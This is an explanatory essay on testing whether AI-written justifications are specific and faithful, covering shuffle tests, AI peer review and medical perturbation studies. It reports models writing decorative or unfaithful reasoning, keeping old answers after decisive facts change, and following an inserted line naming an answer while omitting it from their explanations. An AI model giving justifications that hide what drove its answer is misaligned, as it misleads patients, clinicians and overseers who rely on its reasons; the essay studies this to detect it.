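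If the model at Clinic B reworded the score-only argument for each patient, the similarity between its justifications might fall from 0.66 to 0.40. The excess would then be only 0.02, the same as at Clinic A, even though the justifications would still ignore every patient's bleed.

One remedy is to compare the reasons themselves. Tan's group used a model to label the kind of revision that each comment asked for, and its labels matched human ones for 96% of a sample. For the anticoagulant justifications, an evaluator could label each reason, such as the stroke score, the source of a bleed or the time since it stopped, and count how often each combination occurs. The counts would show that nearly every patient at Clinic B got only the stroke score, even if the wording varied. They wouldn't show whether a reason was true of the patient, because a model that assigned sealed or bleeding ulcers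 to patients at random would also produce varied reasons.

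## Can a justification be matched back to its own case?

Justifications that mention ulcers at random can look as varied as good ones, so telling them apart requires comparing them with the patients' records. The shuffle test makes this comparison for a whole set of justifications. An evaluator scores how well each justification fits its own case, reassigns the justifications to the wrong cases, scores them again, and compares the average scores. If the justifications are generic, the swap should make little difference to the average.

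### How the shuffle test works

The evaluator needs a way to score how well any justification fits any case. A doctor could rate from 0 to 10 how well a justification fits a patient's record, without knowing whether it was written for that patient. A program could instead count how many of the justification's points also appear in an expert's justification for that case.

If s(i, j) is the fit of justification i to case j, and there are n cases, then:

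matched fit = [s(1,1) + s(2,2) + … + s(n,n)] ÷ n

mismatched fit = sum of s(i, j) over all pairs where i and j differ ÷ n(n − 1)

difference = matched fit − mismatched fit

With 100 cases there are 9,900 mismatched pairs, so human raters would score only a random sample.

Chance alone will produce some difference, and a permutation test shows how much to expect. The evaluator randomly assigns one justification to each case, records the average fit, and repeats this many times. If the justifications have no connection with their cases, the average fit of the true pairing should be similar to those of the random pairings.

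p = (1 + number of shuffles that fit at least as well as the true arrangement) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If four of 999 shuffles fit at least as well, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. The test needs a reasonable number of cases. With four cases, there are only 24 ways to assign the justifications, so even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04.

A low p-value shows only that the justifications have some connection with their cases. With thousands of cases, a difference of 0.1 on a ten-point scale could be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the size of the difference is more important than the p-value.

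### Picking the right case from a list

In the identification version, a reader or a model sees one justification and k case records, and picks the record the justification was written for. A random guess is right 1/k of the time.

Suppose a reader gets 40 justifications, each with four records, and has to pick the record that each justification was written for. Random guessing would get about ten right. If the reader gets 18 right, chance is a poor explanation, because guessing would get at least that many only about once in 200 attempts. The evaluator should first mask names, ages and other identifying details, or the reader could use those to find the right record.

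This version is easier to explain than a difference in fit scores, and readers' mistakes are informative. If readers keep confusing patients who have bled with patients who haven't, the justifications probably don't depend on bleeding.

A reader can also fail to match justifications to cases when the justifications are sound. If two of the four patients rightly get the same justification, the reader can only guess which of the two it came from.

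### GPT-4's comments on scientific papers

An early large-scale shuffle test comes from peer review, in which researchers criticize a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4 saw only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper's text, which covered the average ICLR paper but only about half of the average Nature paper.

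The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare its comments with those of human reviewers. It reduced each review to a list of criticisms, looked for criticisms that appeared in two lists, and rated each match from 5 to 10. They kept only matches rated 7 ("strongly related") or higher, because GPT-4 was too lenient with the rest. From these they calculated:

hit rate = GPT-4 comments that match one of the reviewer's comments ÷ all GPT-4 comments

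Human checkers found both steps fairly accurate. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8% for listing the criticisms and 82.4% for matching them.

The researchers shuffled the reviews by pairing GPT-4's comments on each Nature paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR papers, they used human reviews of any other paper from the same year.

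| Average overlap with one human reviewer | Nature journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Another human reviewer, same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4, different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

Researchers measured the overlap between GPT-4's feedback on Nature papers and the human reviews, counting a match with any of a paper's reviewers. The overlap fell from 57.55% to 1.13% when they compared the feedback with reviews of a different paper. They concluded that GPT-4's feedback was specific to each paper, since generic feedback would have matched the wrong reviews nearly as well as the right ones.

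### Were the comments really specific?

The result shows that GPT-4 did not give every author nearly the same feedback, but a weaker kind of generic feedback could also produce this result.

One problem is that subject matter alone can separate two papers. Suppose GPT-4 tells one author to test on more protein datasets and another to test on more traffic datasets. If the human reviewers made the same requests, both comments match before the shuffle and neither matches after it, even though GPT-4 could have written both from a template by filling in a noun from the abstract.

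The difference between the two collections supports this worry. About 10% of the overlap remained after the shuffle at ICLR, compared with 1.4% at the Nature journals. ICLR papers are all about machine learning, while one paper in a Nature category might be about frogs and another about viruses. Other differences between the collections may have contributed, but criticisms seem to transfer more easily between similar papers.

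The hit rate is also of little use for judging comments that no human made. About 42% of GPT-4's comments on Nature papers matched none of the paper's reviewers. These comments added nothing to the overlap before the shuffle, so they couldn't reduce it afterward. If GPT-4 made three specific comments that matched a reviewer's and seven stock remarks that no reviewer in the sample made, the overlap would fall from 30% to zero after the shuffle, even though most of the feedback was generic.

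Other results in the study suggest that GPT-4 did make stock remarks. Two researchers sorted comments on a sample of ICLR papers by type. GPT-4 was 2.19 times as likely as human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets, and it commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often. Humans were 6.71 times as likely to ask for ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Almost any machine learning paper could use another dataset, but a good request for an ablation requires knowing the method's parts.

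Liang's group also asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. About 33% called it less specific than many peer reviewers but more specific than some, 17% about as specific, and 14% more specific than many. The remaining 36% or so presumably rated it lower. Liang and colleagues take these answers as further evidence that the feedback was not generic. The answers give some support for that, but fewer than a third of the researchers thought the feedback was at least as specific as ordinary peer review. One complained that the reasons were "too vague and not domain specific".

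### AI reviews since GPT-4

Newer studies of peer review use much better models, but few of them shuffle AI reviews between papers. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) comes close to doing this. Gusev used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems raised in real reviews, some written by people and some probably by models, and to group those that describe the same problem with the same part of a paper. He then divided the number of problems two reviews shared by the number in the shorter list. This overlap averaged 11.1% for reviews of the same paper and 0.4% for reviews of different papers. When three other models repeated the whole process, the averages were 10.9% to 14.8% for the same paper and 0.5% to 1.0% for different papers.

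This contrast shows that the matching works, but it isn't good evidence that the reviews were specific. A rule that requires the same problem in the same part of a paper will rarely match complaints about two different papers, even if both reviewers only asked for more baselines (existing methods to compare the new one with). An evaluator who wants to find generic criticism needs a looser rule that counts two such requests as a match.

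Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured the embedding similarity of whole reviews, which does pick up shared habits. They compared the human reviews of 60 ICLR submissions with new reviews by AI agents. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 when written by humans, 0.553 when written by Claude and 0.646 when written by GPT-5.1.

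The AI reviews of a single paper were also more alike, at 0.882 compared with 0.811 for humans. Subtracting the average similarity between reviews of different papers from these figures gives something like a shuffle test. Similarity drops by 0.34 for humans and by about 0.24 for GPT-5.1 when the second review is about a different paper. This is a rough calculation, because the same-paper average covers all the AI reviews while the different-paper average covers only GPT-5.1's, but it suggests that GPT-5.1's reviews depended less on the paper than the human reviews did.

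Some of the repeated wording is generic. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and GPT-5.1's most common phrase appeared in 13.3%. No phrase in the human reviews reached 1%. A question that starts with a stock phrase can still end with a detail specific to the paper, but Baumann and colleagues also found complete questions, such as requests for more details, that would suit any paper.

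Models differ a good deal in how specific their feedback is. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 ICLR reviews by Llama contained stock praise such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by humans. GPT also referred to specific figures, tables and equations more often than humans did. *GoodPoint* (2026) describes feedback from untrained models, especially small open ones, as bland and general, and reports that training made it more specific.

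The best evidence that AI reviews can be specific comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to judge whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

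In the study, one AI reviewer criticized a program for simulating molecules. It quoted the line of code that solves the central equation and pointed out that the line had no safeguard for when the data become too similar and the calculation fails. That criticism would make no sense for nearly any other paper. The AI reviewers could open each paper's code and supplementary files and had to limit themselves to five criticisms, so this set-up probably helped make their criticisms specific, along with the newer models. However, the scientists didn't rate specificity directly, and a criticism can be correct and important but still apply to many papers.

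Kim's group also found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. This is a reason not to use one model's review as the standard for judging another's, since reviews from two models with the same habits could seem to fit a paper well only because they agree with each other.

Human reviewers can be vague too. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), a randomized study of 20,000 ICLR reviews, used a model to point out vague or generic comments, among other faults, to the reviewers who wrote them. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. A shuffle test of AI reviews should therefore include human reviews, shuffled in the same way, for comparison.

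### Wrong cases that are nearly right

The remedy for an easy shuffle is to choose harder wrong cases, which share the topic and diagnosis but differ in one decisive fact.

Mr. Adams has never bled, and Mr. Brown's ulcer is now sealed. Suppose two more men, Mr. Clark and Mr. Davis, have the same age, illnesses and stroke score as they do. Mr. Clark has an ulcer that is bleeding now. Mr. Davis bled three weeks ago, and his doctors never found the source.

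A model writes the score-only argument for all four, in different words each time. A doctor rates how well each text suits each man, and gives it 9 out of 10 for Mr. Adams, 5 for Mr. Brown, 1 for Mr. Clark and 5 for Mr. Davis, no matter whose chart it came from. A second model writes a justification for each man that depends on whether and how he bled. These texts score 9 for the right man and an average of 2 for the other three. All the texts score 0 for patients with asthma or migraine. (The ratings are invented.)

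| Average fit | Own case | Patient with another illness | Another of the four men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded score-only texts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Texts based on each man's bleeding | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Both models pass the easy shuffle, which swaps in patients with other illnesses. The difference is 5 for the score-only texts and 9 for the others. In the hard shuffle, which swaps texts among the four men, the difference is 0 for the score-only texts and 7 for the others. The score-only difference is exactly 0 because each man gets an equivalent text however the texts are shuffled, so the average stays at 5.

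The identification test leads to the same conclusion. A reader choosing between Mr. Brown and three people with asthma, migraine and gallstones can pick him out every time from the score-only text. But if the choice is among the four men, a sensible reader will always pick Mr. Adams, because the text suits him best, and will be right for one text in four, which is no better than guessing.

Four men are too few for a convincing permutation test, because the p-value can't go below 1/24. An evaluator would collect many such groups and shuffle only within each one. With 20 groups of four, a difference as large as 7 would almost never arise by chance.

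The same approach would work for peer review. Two papers might propose similar methods for the same task, but one compares its method with 12 existing methods and the other with two. "The paper needs more baselines" would be a reasonable criticism of only the second. Such pairs would be a good test of current models, since *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models complained about insufficient baselines more often than humans did on the same 300 papers. The count alone can't show whether the models made this criticism out of habit or were right more often.

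Someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the difference between the cases should change the reasons. If two patients differ only in eye color, their justifications should be interchangeable, and a difference of zero is the right result. Close matches can also be hard to find among real records. Editing a single fact in an existing case solves this, but the model then has to write a new justification, whereas a shuffle reuses existing ones.

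A justification can score too well even on a hard shuffle by mentioning a detail that its reasoning doesn't use. The text that mentions a detail only in passing would distinguish Mr. Brown from Mr. Adams but not from Mr. Davis, so a group with several kinds of near match is safer than a single pair. The evaluator can also remove sentences that only restate the record and check whether the reader can still identify the patient from what remains.

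### One report for every patient

If every patient were given the same text, shuffling the texts between patients would change nothing, so the difference in score would be zero. The text could still get a high average score if most patients are alike or the scoring method is weak. Researchers who build systems to write radiology reports have measured how high a single repeated text can score.

In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) wrote one report from common sentences about healthy patients, such as "The lungs are clear", and used it for every chest X-ray in a public collection. They compared it with the radiologist's report for each X-ray using BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how much the word sequences in two texts overlap.

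| Report | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model on each measure | 0.310 | 0.380 |
| Same report for everyone | 0.289 | 0.357 |
| Random report from another patient | 0.188 | 0.264 |

A fixed report, identical for every patient, scored nearly as well as the best models without using the images. For one patient with an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, a fixed report that called the heart normal and the lungs clear scored 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L, even though two of its three sentences were wrong. The scores were high because it and the patient's actual report shared a sentence ruling out other problems and used similar wording elsewhere.

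Accuracy at labeling diseases was misleading too. The fixed report scored 91.5% and the best trained model 91.8%, since most patients don't have most diseases. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the reports separated sick patients from healthy ones. On this measure, the fixed report scored 0.500, the same as chance, and the models that Pino and colleagues trained themselves scored only 0.505 and 0.508.

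Later metrics measure medical content instead of wording. GREEN, for example, uses a language model to count clinical errors. This is an improvement, but a fixed report can still score well. In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) assigned every patient the most common report from the training data. On OpenI, a chest X-ray dataset with many normal results, this scored 0.649 on GREEN, and no model working from a single image beat it. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, the same method scored 0.188, while the best model scored 0.320.

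The fixed report did much worse on a score that gives each disease equal weight, however rare. It got 0.040 on OpenI, while LLaVA-Rad, one of the trained models, got 0.308.

Stock sentences can also improve the score of a real report. *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) describes supplementing a model's CT reports with standard statements that organs are normal. This raised the average GREEN score from 0.392 to 0.470 but hardly changed RaTEScore, another radiology metric.

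*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad metrics do not fully explain why a fixed report does well. Its metric uses a language model to split both reports into separate findings, match them, and judge which differences matter clinically, then counts the significant findings that the report missed, got wrong or added without support. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions on 60 studies agreed with 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but considered a quarter of its "significant" errors less serious or not errors at all.

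Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT models with a fixed report describing a normal scan, using four datasets. The fixed report ranked first on three of them, on both GREEN and a new count of significant errors. In 38 of 41 comparisons, a model made significantly more of these errors than the fixed report did. The fixed report misses every disease but never reports one that isn't there, while the models reported more false findings than correct ones. Chest X-ray models did better, and three of them beat the fixed report on MIMIC-CXR.

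Some of the invented findings were almost unrelated to the patient. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of patients whose radiologist had reported it and 49% of those whose radiologist had not. For a better model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. Another model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of all patients in one dataset and in 86% of those whose radiologist had described a prostate.

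These comparisons amount to a shuffle test for a single statement. If a model makes the statement about as often when it is false as when it is true, the statement carries no information about the case, however specific it sounds. An evaluator could likewise compare how often a model writes "his doctors have sealed the ulcer" about patients with and without a sealed ulcer.

A fixed justification is just as useful a baseline. If 90 of a clinic's 100 patients with atrial fibrillation have never bled, the same score-only text might be adequate for all 90. A model that writes adequate justifications for 92% of the patients would then be only two percentage points better than pasting that text into every chart. Its results for the ten patients who have bled would be much better evidence of whether it uses their records.

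## Does the justification change when the facts change?

In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes one fact in a patient's record, gives the edited record to the model in a new conversation, and checks whether the justification and the answer change as they should. Because the test starts from a single record, the evaluator doesn't have to search for closely matched patients.

Models often change their wording, and sometimes their answer, when given the same case twice. The evaluator should therefore also run the unedited case several times. If a model switches its recommendation in 5% of repeat runs, a switch in 6% of edited cases is very weak evidence that the edits affected the recommendation.

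### What each edit should change

A good justification should change when relevant facts change, but not when irrelevant ones do. A fair test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that rewrote its reasons after every edit would look perfect if the evaluator changed only relevant facts.

An evaluator could edit Mr. Brown's record, which says that his ulcer is sealed, in these ways:

| Edit to Mr. Brown's record | Should the reasons change? | Should the advice to take an anticoagulant change? |
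|---|---|---|
| The ulcer is still bleeding | yes | yes, he should wait |
| He has never bled | yes | no |
| He used to be a teacher, not a bus driver | no | no |
| The same facts, in a more anxious tone | no | no |

Mr. Adams's case is Mr. Brown's with the bleed removed. Both men should take an anticoagulant, so this edit doesn't change the right answer, but it should change the justification. Only Mr. Brown's justification has to explain why the drug is safe enough so soon after a bleed.

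A model that wrote the score-only text every time would give the right answer after three of these four edits. An evaluator who looked only at answers would notice the problem only if the test happened to include an ulcer that was still bleeding. Reading the justification exposes the problem sooner, because the text stays the same even when the bleed is removed from the record.

It helps to write down the expected answer before running the test, because random answers could pass a test that checks only whether the answer changed. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), an audit of medical models that interpret images, checks whether the answer changed to the one the edit implies.

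Some edits have an expected answer that anyone can calculate, though most clinical edits are harder to score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) uses a question about the first dose of heparin for a man who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL, or 1,500 units. If he weighs 100 kg, the dose is 3,000 units, so both the working and the answer have to change.

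### Experiments from 2023

Three papers from 2023 shaped the later tests. Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that could push a model toward a particular answer, such as examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence. Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and altered the chain of thought, for instance by truncating or rewording it, to see whether the answer depended on it. Atanasova and colleagues compared the reasons models stated with the features that drove their decisions.

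These tests mainly measured faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that such tests have to intervene on the model because a checklist can verify what a text states but not why the model stated it. None of the three papers focused specifically on medicine, where some edits matter far more than others.

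### Thirty kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues, whose mountain sickness example showed a chain that ignored the word "chronic", applied these methods to medicine. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Nine were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including four specialized in medicine. Two were small open reasoning models, and three were closed models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study used about 364,000 model outputs.

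Of the 30 kinds of edit, 17 changed the model's chain and 13 changed the question. The edits to questions came in six families:

- leaving out a sentence
- changing the patient's age or sex
- adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily"
- negating a finding, so that "reports" becomes "does not report"
- reversing a word for severity, such as "mild" to "severe"
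- changing a period of time, such as "two weeks" to "two years"

The researchers expected a faithful chain to react to a missing sentence or to a different age, sex, finding or severity. They expected the irrelevant sentences and the new time periods to have no effect on it, although they concede that timing sometimes matters.

For each edit to age, sex, findings or severity, they then recorded whether the 11 open models mentioned the new fact in their new chains and whether their answers changed. This gave 10,615 results.

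| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The chains mentioned the new fact only 10.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues call the share of cases in which neither the chain nor the answer responded the Chain-Decoupling Rate:

Chain-Decoupling Rate = edits that the chain doesn't register and that leave the answer unchanged ÷ all edits that the chain should register

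Nine of the 11 models had rates between 68% and 96%. A low rate is not necessarily good. Meditron-7B had the lowest, at 25.6%, but in 52.5% of cases it changed its answer without mentioning the new fact, which is arguably worse.

In all nine of the ordinary open models, adding an irrelevant sentence also changed a larger share of the answers themselves than reversing a word for severity did (19% versus 11% for Qwen2.5-14B). The comparison is rough because a sentence could be added to any question, but only about 14% of questions contained a severity word that could be reversed.

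### Corrupting or removing the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the chains. They altered each chain, for example by cutting it in half, deleting a step, swapping two steps, changing a number or inserting a neutral sentence. They then removed its answer and asked the model to continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. The largest drop, 4.1 points, was for OpenBioLLM-8B, which writes extremely short chains.

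In another test, they asked the nine ordinary open models to answer without a chain. The median model was 0.4 points more accurate that way. Three models were more than ten points less accurate with a chain, including Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 12.1 points.

These results suggest that the models didn't need their chains to answer exam questions. They are weaker evidence that bad reasoning has no effect, because the corruption was mild and the model could still see the question and solve it again. None of the alterations inserted a false medical claim, and the rule that changed a random number could have changed the "2" in "Step 2".

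Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains are decorative, but they don't conclude that the chains are unfaithful. If a model picks apixaban for Mr. Brown by default and then writes a correct account of the bleeding risks, that account is decorative. It becomes unfaithful if the model adds that it chose apixaban because of his ulcer.

### How much does the 72.9% prove?

The clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found that the original answer nearly always remained defensible, so the unchanged answers are not the problem. The 72.9% figure is worrying only if the chains should have changed, which is doubtful for many of the edits.

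Most of the edits behind the figure changed the patient's age or sex, and many of these changes have no bearing on the question. The negation rule fitted about 10% of the 800 questions, and the severity rule about 14%. The researchers applied two versions of each rule, which makes roughly 380 of the 965 edits per model, so the remaining 60% or so must be changes of age or sex.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues give the example of a 24-year-old man with diarrhea and patchy inflammation of the bowel. If the patient were a woman, the patchy inflammation would still be the most specific sign of the disease, and a good explanation would have no reason to mention her sex. The Chain-Decoupling Rate would count that omission as a failure. Xu and colleagues also have a fairness measure that penalizes models whose accuracy varies after the same swaps, so they recognize that reacting to a swap can be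 wrong.

The clinicians had doubts about the edited questions too. One rated 27% of them invalid and 37% borderline. The other was more lenient but still rated 40% borderline. The finding that 98.5% of answers remained defensible therefore covers questions a clinician considered ambiguous. About a quarter of the sample had also only gained an irrelevant sentence, which could hardly change the right answer.

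Many of the questions aren't about patients. "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?", for example, tests textbook knowledge. The changes to age and sex fitted only 3% to 30% of the questions outside MedQA because so few describe a person. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. For the three closed models, the researchers stored only the answers, so nobody can tell whether the reasoning reflected the edits.

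The rule for detecting a mention was crude. It looked for the new word in the chain or, after a negation, for any negative phrase. One of the researchers checked 150 chains and dropped 28 as unclear. On the rest, the rule had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.49, so about half of the chains it counted as responding to the change did not. Xu and colleagues argue that this error favors the models and makes 72.9% a conservative figure. They also had Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models under test, judge whether each chain used the new fact in its reasoning. Its judgments agreed with the human labels much better than the rule's did (a kappa of 0.75 instead of 0.41). Rates for individual models moved by up to nine points in either direction, but the overall rate hardly changed, at 74.3%.

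A model could also process a new fact without mentioning it in the chain. For example, it might take into account that the patient is now 75 but leave the age out because it makes no difference to the answer. Xu and colleagues accept this possibility and point to the tests with corrupted and missing chains, which don't depend on detecting a mention. But those tests examine what caused the answer, so they can't show whether a reader could tell from the chain that the model had considered the new fact. If the fact matters, the justification should include it, however the model reached its answer.

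The study is good evidence that small models often write explanations of exam questions that don't change when the questions are edited. It doesn't show how often current models miss a fact that matters to a patient.

### Removing facts from the question

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, giving 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer.

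Afolabi and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. But an exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a sound answer can stay the same when any one of them is removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed. This is misleading, because they calculated the rate of helpful deletions only over the 8 to 14 questions that each model originally got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which also removes text to test clinical explanations, cautions that this method measures sensitivity and does not reveal the model's internal mechanism.

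Replacing a fact with a realistic alternative is usually more informative than deleting it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this for MedQA questions and compares how much each fact affects the answer with how often the explanation mentions it. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it. This is the reverse of a decorative detail, which appears in the explanation but doesn't affect the answer. However, this is only one question, and the paper's overall score for GPT-3.5 was too uncertain to be very informative (0.50, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77).

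### Changing one fact so that the diagnosis changes

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 5,383 pairs of synthetic patients in which a small edit should change the diagnosis. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. The two versions differ only in his own medical history. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung himself, which makes another one likely. In the edited version, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung.

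The researchers counted how often a model that got the original right gave the same diagnosis for the edited patient.

| Model | Right on the original | Right on both | Kept the old diagnosis, when right on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

When GPT-5 got the original diagnosis right, it switched to the correct new diagnosis only about 29% of the time and to a different wrong one about 19% of the time.

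Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors by what the reasoning contained. GPT-5's reasoning omitted the decisive evidence in just over a third of them. In the rest, it mentioned the evidence but either didn't work through the implications or included a made-up explanation that fit the evidence to the old diagnosis. Checking only whether the text mentions the new fact would have missed all the errors in this second group.

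The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and the models did poorly even before the edit. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, which is much better support than Xu's edits have. But there are no scores from physicians diagnosing the same patients, so it's hard to tell how often a good doctor would fail too.

### Mentioning the change and keeping the old answer

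The most useful recent test concerns drug safety, where the right answer follows from a written rule. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, wrote short patient cases based on warnings from official guidelines. They then changed a fact that determines whether the warning applies, such as age, kidney function or pregnancy. Experts checked every question. The researchers gave 28 models the test, which has 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 about changed ones.

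Every model did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% to 45.1%. On average, models got both halves of a linked pair right only 20.0% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.3% on this measure, and GPT-5.2 scored 29.2%.

Models were better at adding a warning than at dropping one. They were right 57.7% of the time when the change made a warning apply, and 37.1% when it made the warning irrelevant. For example, one rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min, but the patient in the question has a value of 52. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the 52 and wrote that no drug on the list needed a lower dose. It then cited a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys and chose tramadol as its answer.

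This pattern was common. Among responses that failed to drop a warning, 85.6% still mentioned the changed fact in the rationale, and 69.8% kept the same choice of drug. The small models in Xu's study mostly left the new fact out. The models here usually included it, perhaps because the questions were about that fact, but they often didn't take it into account. The passing-mention text for Mr. Brown has the same fault.

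Part of the difficulty may come from the question format, because the right choice is often "None of the above" once a warning no longer applies. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bedi and colleagues in which models did much worse on medical exam questions after a similar option replaced the correct one. Some models may avoid such an option regardless of the patient's facts.

Hou and colleagues also found that models responded well to some changes. Accuracy averaged 84.5% on changed cases where pregnancy was the deciding fact, and the commercial models averaged 96.4% on the changed questions in obstetrics and gynecology. Many drugs have a well-known warning for pregnant patients, so the answer follows directly from that fact. Accuracy was only 30.0% when the change concerned another medical condition that triggers a rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception to the general pattern, since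 it dropped warnings (77.9%) slightly more reliably than it added them (74.6%). In the pairs it got right, the researchers found that it tended to tie each judgment explicitly to the condition in the rule.

An evaluator therefore shouldn't test responsiveness with one kind of fact and assume the result applies to others. A model could handle every change in pregnancy status correctly and still miss the difference between a sealed ulcer and a bleeding one.

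### Edits that a model should ignore

The opposite failure is to react to an irrelevant change. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases, including real patients' Reddit posts, to change the patient's gender or tone. Models and ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% compared with 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about ten points when the patient wrote more emotionally or colloquially.

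Changing the tone can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, but selecting cases this way almost guarantees that. The models are old, and the study measured decisions rather than justifications, but having experts screen the edits would work equally well for studying justifications.

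Rewriting a case can accidentally change its facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had models decide on complaints that a program had rewritten in different people's styles. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 3.3% of the rewrites had altered an important fact, and GPT-5.2 judged that 11.7% had, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Without the suspect rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied 4.7% of the time instead of 5.0%, but this small difference is reassuring only if the two models caught most of the errors.

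Deb Purkayastha and colleagues made their edits less carefully. They added a description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 exam questions and found that 20.3% of answers changed across six models. Some questions were already about other people, including a newborn, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable reactions to a confusing case.

Afolabi and colleagues tested a more blatant distraction by adding a line to each question that named one option as correct. When the line was wrong, GPT-5 chose the option it named 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the line in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A person might reasonably trust such a line, but a justification that omits it hides what probably decided the answer. The models resisted the kind of cue that Turpin's group had studied. After three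 examples with the right answer in position B, they wrongly picked B only 1% to 2% of the time.

Irrelevant context can change the stated reasons as well as the answer. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on refund and claim decisions under written policies, with three similar past cases beside each request. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs.

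The model approved the guest's request all six times when it appeared alongside three weak complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. In one of its reasons, it called the lack of hot water a "significant difference". When the past cases were three serious complaints, such as a rental with no running water, the model refused all six times and once called the same problem a "minor inconvenience". The guest's request was the same throughout, and neither set of past cases included decisions.

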